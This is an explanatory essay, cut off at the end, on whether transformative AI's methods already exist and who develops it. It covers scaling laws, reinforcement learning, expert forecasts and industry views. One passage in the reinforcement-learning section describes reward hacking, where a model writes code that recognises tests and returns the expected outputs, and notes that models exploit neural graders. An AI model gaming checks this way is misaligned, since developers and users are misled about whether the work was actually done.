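# Are the technologies for transformative AI already in place, and are they being developed by a few small private groups?

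## The two claims and the terms they use

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who argue about when it might arrive often make two claims together. The first is that the methods and hardware needed to build it already exist. The second is that only a few small private research groups are developing it.

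Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, came close to the first claim when he wrote in a blog post that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in *Generative AI in Heritage Practice*, 2025). AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. It is related to transformative AI but not the same thing, and saying that we know how to build it is slightly weaker than saying that the technologies are already in place. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), an essay on international AI governance, makes a recent version of the second claim, placing the main chokepoints of advanced AI (computing power, cloud services, and the development and deployment of models) in a small number of firms. People who repeat this claim tend to confuse a small number of firms with firms that are themselves small.

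The two claims are independent. One is about a technology and the other is about the organisations that work on it, so showing that one is true does not settle the other. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that states were heavily involved in developing nuclear weapons and space exploration, whereas private companies are developing powerful AI. Nuclear weapons show that a technology can be in place without being in private hands, since they existed after 1945 but no private group owned one. For AI, both claims could be true, only the first, only the second, or neither.

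| | A few small private groups lead development | Development is widespread, or lies with large companies or governments |
|---|---|---|
| The methods and hardware exist | A handful of groups can reach transformative AI by building and spending more, and most of that work happens out of public view. | Many organisations, or a few very large or public ones, can build transformative AI from known methods, and no small private group can keep it to itself. |
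| Something essential is missing | A few small groups lead a technology that falls short, and a discovery made elsewhere could end their lead. | Transformative AI waits on a discovery that could come from a university, a government laboratory or a company almost anywhere. |

The two claims are independent, but the same facts can bear on both. If the known methods work only with enormous amounts of computing power, that alone limits how many groups can use them. If anyone can read the methods in published papers, a few groups will struggle to stay ahead. Each claim could also be false in many different ways. "In place" might mean a finished system or only a known method for building one, and a few groups can dominate a field without being small or private.

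### Transformative AI and AGI

The usual definition of transformative AI goes back to a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it in two forms. The short form is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, there is also a longer form, which a system meets by fitting any one of three descriptions:

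1. AI can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
2. AI can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
3. A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

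Karnofsky acknowledges that neither form strictly implies the other, and the difference matters for the first claim. Nobody could say that AI meets the short definition until the transition is under way. The test about jobs concerns what a system can do, so in principle someone could run it before any employer had bought the system. The test about science falls between the two, because a system would have the ability before anyone could judge what it led to.

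Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it had in mind a far larger change than people usually mean by a "transformative technology". The warning was reasonable. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), found definitions ranging from the reorganisation of single industries to a new industrial revolution, and settled on something in the middle. Under the least demanding definitions, the first claim is easy to defend and rather uninteresting.

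Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels of transformative AI. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that a motivated group could not undo even with the knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI could change one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI, with no qualifier, would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also be extreme enough to change the long-run trend in measures of human progress. They illustrate this with a plot of economic output and war-making capacity over four thousand years, in which both curves turn sharply upwards around the industrial revolution. No single later technology had a comparable effect.

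Karnofsky uses "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative", the highest of their levels and the one at stake in the first claim. When they wrote, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone already thought it plausible that wider use of existing AI could reach the lowest level with no further technical advance. This does not show that the highest level is within reach.

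*Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, distinguishes AGI, which is defined by a system's abilities, from transformative AI, which is defined by its effects. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of the first use. Their proposal, from Google DeepMind, splits cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would score a system on each faculty against a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of those adults on every faculty, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost any of them.

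Other definitions set different standards. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale of generality whose top level is a system that can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated individual as the standard and say explicitly that their measure does not directly predict automation or economic effect. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, ties AGI to most economically valuable work, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. That definition is very close to Karnofsky's test about jobs.

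AI could be transformative without being general. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that can analyse the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system might be useless at running a shop or calming an angry customer, and so fail any reasonable test for AGI, but it would still be transformative.

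A company could also have AGI for some time before AI transformed anything. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when society begins to change measurably. In American manufacturing, broad productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. But software spreads much faster than wiring, and Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming that AI will take as long.

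### How a current model is made and used

The leading general-purpose systems use deep learning. A model is a network of simple numerical units arranged in layers, and the strengths of the connections between units are numbers called the model's weights or parameters. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a useful example because its team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published the data and code for its six models along with the weights. The largest model has about 379 billion parameters and uses about 24 billion of them at each step.

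Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from those before it. Its prediction is a set of probabilities, one for each of the 250,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. For a passage of N tokens the error, or loss, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

which is low when the model gave a high probability to what actually came next. After each batch of text the algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. The K2 team's largest model went through 450,000 such steps with about 34 million tokens in each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in all. By the end the loss was near 0.98, which works out at a probability of roughly 38% on the correct token (as a geometric mean). A shorter stage on more carefully chosen data then extended the amount of text the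 model can take in at once, from about 8,000 tokens to about half a million.

In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. An automatic check of the answer can provide the score for mathematics and code, while scores for tone or helpfulness usually come from human preferences. The K2 team trained five versions of its largest model this way, each on a different kind of work, in settings such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. The team then merged the five sets of weights, which took a few minutes, and trained the merged model further on demonstrations of good work. The reinforcement learning and the training on demonstrations together took about 13 days. Pretraining uses most of the computing power.

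Inference means running a finished model. The model receives a prompt, computes probabilities for the next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Ordinary use does not change the weights. Many recent models produce a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before the answer, so hard questions can take far more computing power than easy ones. The weights are stored as a file. For the largest K2 model the file is 758 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so copying the model costs little even though making it was very expensive.

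An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, gives it a goal and access to tools such as a browser, a code editor or a store of notes. The model outputs an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model outputs the next action. The loop may run for hundreds of rounds. This is how a model that predicts text can book a flight or repair a program. If a test fails during a repair, for example, the failure message is added to the text the model uses to produce its next action.

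### Compute and the H100-equivalent

Each of these stages uses compute, the computing power used for training, testing and running models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own their chips and others rent them, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* separates the compute a company uses for research, training and inference from the compute it owns.

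Chips differ a good deal in speed, so a count of chips means little by itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. It leaves out memory, so the H200, which the K2 team used to train its models, counts as exactly one H100 because it has the same peak speed, despite having much more memory. It also leaves out the connections between chips, which affect performance too. The K2 team had to keep some of the traffic in its training runs within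 groups of eight chips, because only the fast links inside a single server could carry it.

### Why forecasters ask the two questions

The first claim affects how soon transformative AI could come. If the methods and hardware exist, the remaining wait depends on money, construction and adoption, all of which forecasters can project from trends. If something essential is missing, the wait depends on a discovery, which is hard to predict from trends. Karnofsky faced this problem in 2016. Surveys and trend lines seemed to offer little, so he and a few technical advisers tried to list the main problems researchers still had to solve, and he estimated a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Sarma and colleagues describe another kind of forecast, which projects when available compute will reach an anchor, typically an estimate of the human brain's computation.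 These forecasts are informative only if compute is the obstacle.

The choice of target matters at least as much. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are now outdated, but the 69-year gap between two such similar-sounding targets is a good reason to define the target before asking for a date.

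The second claim bears on who would have transformative AI and who could anticipate it. When a company develops a new capability, its staff may be the only people who know about it for a while. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use internally and have not released. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes a worst case in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. It proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, along with protection for whistleblowers. The reporting rules would be much easier to enforce with a few developers than with hundreds, although officials would still need the legal power to investigate them.

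## What it means for a technology to be already in place

People who say that the technologies for transformative AI are already in place rarely mean that somebody has a finished system. They mean that the way to one is open, and there are three readings of that:

- The scaling reading: today's methods would be enough if developers gave them more compute and data.
- The engineering reading: today's methods would be enough with the ordinary improvements that developers make all the time, such as cleaner training data, more efficient networks and better tools for agents.
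- The research reading: some necessary ideas are still unknown, but today's research process, which now includes AI itself, will find them in time.

Each reading claims less than the one above it, so evidence against the scaling reading does not rule out the other two. Any of the three could be true even if transformative AI is not near. Similarly, physicists have understood the reactions behind fusion power since the middle of the twentieth century, but engineers are still working towards a commercial power station. The research reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "in place", because it refers to existing laboratories rather than an existing technology. It is included because some people who expect AGI fairly soon believe something like it.

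### Where the idea comes from

In a 2016 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the term "prosaic AI" for AGI that developers could build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought this was a real possibility. A large neural network might reproduce the quick judgments people make without deliberating, simple additions such as memory might supply much of the rest, and some form of reinforcement learning might train the whole system. This is the engineering reading, though Christiano offered it as a case to prepare for, not as a prediction. If no great insight was coming, safety researchers could start working on the methods they already had instead of waiting for one.

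Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, made a bolder case in 2020. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could do simple versions of many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. According to Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis, which is the scaling reading, once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they need only train larger networks on more varied data. More sophisticated behaviour will then appear, because learning it is the easiest way to reduce the network's errors. Branwen contrasted this with a weak version, close to the research reading, in which researchers still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, and compute matters mainly because it lets them try more ideas.

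Researchers at DeepMind came close to the strong version in 2022, when they wrote that an agent for a very wide range of tasks "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". *Position* (2026) quotes this sentence and disagrees with it. The paper accepts that scaling works but points to diminishing returns, and recommends building systems around agents instead of relying on a single ever larger model.

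### Would someone in 2020 have been right?

Suppose a researcher had said in 2020 that everything needed for transformative AI was in place. The researcher already had the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. Reinforcement learning had already produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. But there were no reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

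Read as a claim that scaling alone would be enough, this would have described the next six years poorly. Developers did scale up, but they also trained models on human preferences, demonstrations of good work and problems with checkable answers, and they wrote software that let models use tools. They still start by training a plain text predictor, but they then spend so much effort turning it into something else that prediction alone seems to fall short at any scale they can afford. Prediction might be enough at some larger scale, but a method that works only with unaffordable amounts of compute is not in place in any useful sense.

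The engineering reading fits better. A reasoning model combines a pretrained transformer with reinforcement learning, and both existed in 2020. The general pattern of progress also fits this reading. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year. It attributes most of this to the accumulation of many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

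In hindsight, it is easy to count every system made of neural networks and rewards as ordinary engineering, and then almost nothing could refute the engineering reading. A fairer test is whether a competent team at the time could have scheduled the improvement with a reasonable idea of what it would cost and do. Training on human preferences passes this test, since OpenAI was already doing it in 2020. Reasoning models are a borderline case. The method looks simple now, but in 2020 nobody knew whether rewarding a language model for correct answers would teach it to solve problems in general, and it took four years to find out. So the researcher would have been right about the components but too confident about how to combine them.

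If "already in place" allows for further research, the claim would have been true, but it would have been nearly as true in 1990, if researchers had 34 years to find reasoning models. The claim is informative only with a deadline for that research, and the deadline depends on how fast research goes.

The example only partly supports the engineering reading, because transformative AI has not arrived. The methods of 2020, plus six years of work, were enough to produce the models of 2026. With further work, the same methods may or may not be enough to produce transformative AI.

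### The argument, premise by premise

The case for saying that the technologies are in place has four premises.

1. Current methods keep improving as developers add compute, data and refinements.
2. Any ability that models still lack is either unnecessary for transformative AI or reachable by extending current methods.
3. Developers can get the chips, power, data and money that this takes.
4. AI speeds up whatever research remains.

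The next four sections examine these premises, on which the readings depend to different degrees. The scaling reading depends on the first three, including a strict version of the second, in which "extending" current methods means only enlarging them. The engineering reading depends on looser versions of the same three, and the fourth would only speed up progress. The research reading could be true even if the second premise is false. If current methods cannot be extended far enough, researchers have to find new ones, and the fourth premise is then the reason to think "in time" means less than a century.

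Defenders of the second premise can answer the objection that models lack some ability in two ways: the ability might be unnecessary, or it might be reachable. Karnofsky's example of an AI scientist, for instance, could transform society even if it were bad at running a shop. But defenders who wait to see which abilities arrive, and then call the others unnecessary, can never be wrong. The premise is meaningful only if they say in advance, for each missing ability, which answer they are giving.

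Sarma and colleagues call the first two premises together the "capability crux" and describe it as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. A crux is a question whose answer would change somebody's forecast. This one has two parts. The first is whether scaling laws, the regular relationships between training compute and a model's error, will continue to deliver gains, and the second is whether the resulting abilities will amount to general intelligence. People who answer yes to both are often said to believe in scaling, but the position Sarma and colleagues describe also includes tool use, better training techniques and incremental changes to the architecture. It is therefore the engineering reading, and arguments against pure scaling do not apply to it.

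Opponents range from researchers who expect a few targeted innovations to close the gap to critics who think current systems lack any real understanding of the world. Sarma and colleagues also describe an especially strong form of scepticism, in which current AI can neither reach AGI nor invent the methods that would, so people have to make the conceptual leaps. That would greatly weaken the fourth premise, since AI could still write code and run experiments for human researchers but could not supply the ideas they were missing.

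Sarma and colleagues would settle the matter by looking at models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect such models to do better on benchmarks, so the informative test would be how they handle unfamiliar problems, questions about cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. If performance on these stayed brittle despite a huge increase in compute, the case that something is missing would be much stronger.

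The probability that all four premises hold depends on whether they tend to be true together. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a sceptical essay from 2023, splits a similar question into many parts. It gives a 60% chance that researchers will develop the necessary algorithms in time, which it calls optimistic, and multiplies this by ten other factors to reach the figure in its title. One reader objected in the discussion of the essay that the factors tend to come true together, so the joint probability is higher than the product of the separate ones. Four premises with a probability of 80% each have a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of all holding if they are independent, but an 80% chance if they are always true or false together.

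These four premises affect one another. Better models attract money for chips, and AI that speeds up research makes missing abilities easier to develop. But a few disappointing years would discourage investors and leave weaker AI to help with the research. Mixed outcomes, in which some premises hold comfortably and others fail badly, are therefore less likely than they look when each premise is judged alone.

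### What AI researchers and forecasters think

The survey that critics of scaling cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% from people affiliated mainly with a university and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on (55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI), so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people.

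The Decoder's headline goes beyond the question, which was about scaling up all current approaches, not just language models. Someone who expected AGI from today's language models plus a better form of memory could honestly have answered "very unlikely". The result is good evidence that most of these researchers rejected the scaling reading, but it leaves the engineering and research readings open.

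The same survey also suggests what respondents thought was missing. About 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic instead of learned weights. Relying so heavily on symbolic AI would be a much larger change than ordinary engineering. However, respondents gave these estimates just before reasoning models came into wide use.

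AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Sarma and colleagues record a rise from about 8% for o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro by early 2026. Genewein and colleagues list more striking results from 2026, including the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. These results don't show that the 76% were wrong, because much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and agents and not from scale alone. But "current approaches" now refers to different methods, and we can't infer from the survey what the same people would think about scaling up the methods of December 2026.

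A second source of opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel of more than 300 experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry, and AI policy, along with about 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on the first three surveys, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer.

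The panel had instead predicted what percentage of its own members would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality. A panellist who was certain that 23% would choose "rapid", and that most would choose something else, should have answered 23%, so the figure is not a probability and is only weak evidence of how likely rapid progress is. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its wording, and *Introducing LEAP*, its summary of the results, now gives the figure as a share of panellists.

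The Forecasting Research Institute asked clearer questions between April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

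The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale running up to the rise of humans. This question comes closer than any other in either survey to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Experts gave a 24% chance that the effect would be on the level of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be on the level above, for a total of 35%. Nine months earlier, the total was 32%.

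These forecasts are about dates and effects, so they bear on the three readings only indirectly. Sarma and colleagues find that people who expect scaling to suffice usually expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while those who think deep learning needs substantial new ideas expect it in the 2030s, the 2040s or later. The panel's median of 2050 looks closer to the second group's forecasts, but this is weak evidence that the panel shares that group's view, because its definition of AGI is demanding and includes a price.

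The panel may also be underestimating the speed of progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three. The panel may have been too cautious about mathematics as well. In 2025 the median expert saw a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. One of the seven concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, and Genewein and colleagues include an AI-constructed proof about a forced version of those equations among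 the results of 2026.

### Four positions from inside the industry

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given some of the earliest dates for transformative AI. In January 2025 he predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. A year later he expected models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sarma and colleagues use him as their example of someone who believes in scaling. But he describes the mechanism in the fourth premise, a loop in which AI that is good at coding and research produces the next generation of AI. Someone who relies on that loop does not have to believe that today's methods are sufficient as they stand.

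Sam Altman's claim to know how to build AGI also dates from January 2025, when he said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second presidential term. In February he wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view (Fortune, 2025). By January 2026 he was saying that AI had begun to move past human-level AGI towards superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). No other head of a frontier developer has stated the engineering reading as plainly, though Altman has given less detail than Amodei about how the remaining steps would go.

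Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is more cautious and holds a version of the research reading. In August 2025 he expected something that could reasonably be called AGI in five to ten years. In January 2026 he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, though not from models built exactly like today's, and said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". He said that models still lacked the ability to learn from a few examples, continuous learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

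Ilya Sutskever changed his position the most. As a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, he did as much as anyone to make scaling the industry's main strategy. In a November 2025 interview, he said the years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling that was giving way to another age of research, with much bigger computers. He thought current models generalise far worse than people do, and expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive in five to twenty years.

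All four have commercial reasons for their views. Forecasts of imminent AGI help Altman and Amodei justify enormous spending on data centres. Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, a research company with much less compute than its largest rivals, so it benefits if ideas matter more than scale. Still, Hassabis and Sutskever know the methods intimately, and both think something is missing, though neither expects to wait very long for it.

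### Gaps that have closed before

When people list the abilities that AI lacks, optimists reply that AI keeps gaining the abilities on such lists. In the early 2010s the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test using sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". A program would supposedly need common sense to know what "it" refers to. By 2019 language models answered about 90% of these questions correctly. On a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and several models had passed 86% by 2024. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute described tasks of more than a few hours as a remaining human advantage, but one that could soon change. In May 2026 the research organisation METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take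 a skilled person about three hours.

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, bases a forecast on this record. New sources of progress have appeared every couple of years, so another may well appear when the present ones run out. This is quite a good argument for the research reading, since it does not depend on knowing what the next source will be.

Sceptics can answer that the record is selective. People remember chess, Go and the trophy in the suitcase because those gaps closed. They are less likely to mention continual learning, which was a recognised problem for neural networks in the 1980s and was still on Hassabis's list in 2026. Some gaps also closed much later than developers had promised. Several companies expected driverless cars to be common by about 2020, but at the end of 2024 these cars provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. And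 passing a test may not close the gap it was meant to measure. Researchers later found that language models could answer many of Levesque's questions from patterns in the wording.

Writing the list first and counting afterwards avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with benchmarks and found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three of them. They made their forecasts before the results were known, so hindsight cannot explain the error. However, benchmarks only measure abilities that someone can score. Reinforcement learning also needs a score, so progress on benchmarks may be a poor guide to progress on abilities that are hard to score, such as good judgment over several months of work.

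A better test is under way. The institute asked its panellists to name the most serious cognitive limitations of AI, listed the most common answers, and had the panel forecast how many experts would still regard each one as serious at the end of 2030. Until then, the record gives optimists more support for the claim that gaps are closing than for the claim that they will all close. Transformative AI does not require every gap to close, but a single necessary one that stays open could hold it back. Many past gaps closed only with a new way of training or using models in addition to more compute, which makes the engineering and research readings plausible but counts against the scaling reading.

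## The training methods in use and how far scaling them goes

Developers currently improve their models in three main ways. They pretrain larger models on more text, they use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and they let the finished model do more computation before it answers. The premise that current methods keep improving covers all three, but only pretraining has a well-tested formula for predicting how much a model will improve with more compute.

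### Larger pretraining

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every word a person will write. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited text. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

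The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind's Chinchilla model, after which people usually name this law, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Ten times the compute, split evenly, therefore multiplies N and D by √10, or about 3.16 each. That gives a model with 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and a predicted loss of

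1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the law and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit gives a higher floor, about 1.82, and with their constants the same tenfold increase lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.92. Both sets of constants apply only to the data and methods of the original experiments. Loss also depends on the test text and how developers split it into tokens, so 1.94 for Chinchilla can't be compared with 0.98 for the largest K2 model. The general pattern has held up better than the constants. More compute lowers the loss fairly regularly, with diminishing returns, though Genewein and colleagues point to cases in which simple scaling laws fail.

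A fall from 1.94 to 1.86 looks like a poor return on ten times the compute. But most of the 1.94 is the floor, which no model can get below. Only about 0.25 of it was ever open to improvement, and the tenfold increase removes 29% of that. (A hundredfold increase would remove about half.)

Small differences per token also compound. If the loss falls by 0.07, the model assigns the correct token a probability about 7% higher on average, which makes the probability of a 100-token passage more than a thousand times higher. The improvement is probably uneven, with much of it in harder tokens, such as the next step of a proof, because even a weak model can finish a common phrase.

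Test results also suggest that the gains from scaling are larger than they look. Epoch AI found that on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models trained with less than about 10²⁴ operations mostly did no better than guessing. Beyond that point, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 12 percentage points. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth roughly one standard deviation on human exams, enough to take a median candidate to about the 84th percentile. The estimate comes largely from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and has wide error bars. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year.

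Developers can forecast a larger model's loss quite well before paying to train it, but not what the model will be able to do at that loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, concedes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on modern data either. Near that limit, progress in loss would appear to slow, even if each small improvement mattered more than the last.

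### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

For this kind of training, developers collect problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the mark for each attempt rewards or penalizes the whole chain of reasoning behind the answer.

One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem with each other. It gives each attempt a number that determines how strongly, and in which direction, the attempt changes the weights:

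advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems that pretraining has already enabled the model to solve occasionally.

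Complete training recipes are public, and the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists one with four stages. Developers first train the model on examples of worked reasoning, then apply reinforcement learning to reasoning problems. Next they train it on a selection of its own best answers, and finally they apply reinforcement learning to tasks of all kinds. Where possible, they use fixed rules to assign rewards, because a model can learn to exploit a neural network that grades it.

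The basic technique is mature, but there is no agreement on how far it can go. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) raises the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already had, in which case gains might level off until somebody pretrains a better model. The line between bringing out an ability and creating one can be blurry. A model that can complete a fifty-step proof once in a billion attempts has the ability in some sense, but nobody can use it. Training that raises the success rate to one in two has, for practical purposes, created a new ability.

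The same essay asks how quickly developers can build new training tasks, and whether reward hacking will slow them down. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended work, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. A task with a weak check can do more harm than good, because the model will learn to exploit the check. Developers therefore have to build tasks carefully, and having more chips does not automatically get that work done.

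### More computation at inference

A trained model can use extra computation to write a longer chain of thought, in which it may correct its own mistakes, or to make many separate attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares more training to better intuition and more inference to more careful thought.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

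1 − 0.95^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is about 40% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. But someone still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. For programs with good tests, this takes little compute. Having one good business plan among a hundred mostly bad ones is much less useful, because it is harder to identify.

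The returns also diminish. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, it published charts on which accuracy on a school mathematics competition rose in nearly a straight line with compute. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much compute as the one before. Forethought warns that many readers misread such charts.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent progress mostly doesn't depend on spending ever more on each answer, which would be hard to sustain. Falling prices make this more plausible. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold each year. It is still unclear how much extra thinking helps with questions where neither the model nor anyone else can easily tell a good answer from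 a bad one.

### The acceleration of 2024

Individual benchmarks are poor for measuring progress over several years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The underlying idea comes from the statistics of exams. For a related index of mathematics, Epoch AI models the probability that a system answers a question correctly as

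σ(a × (θ − b))

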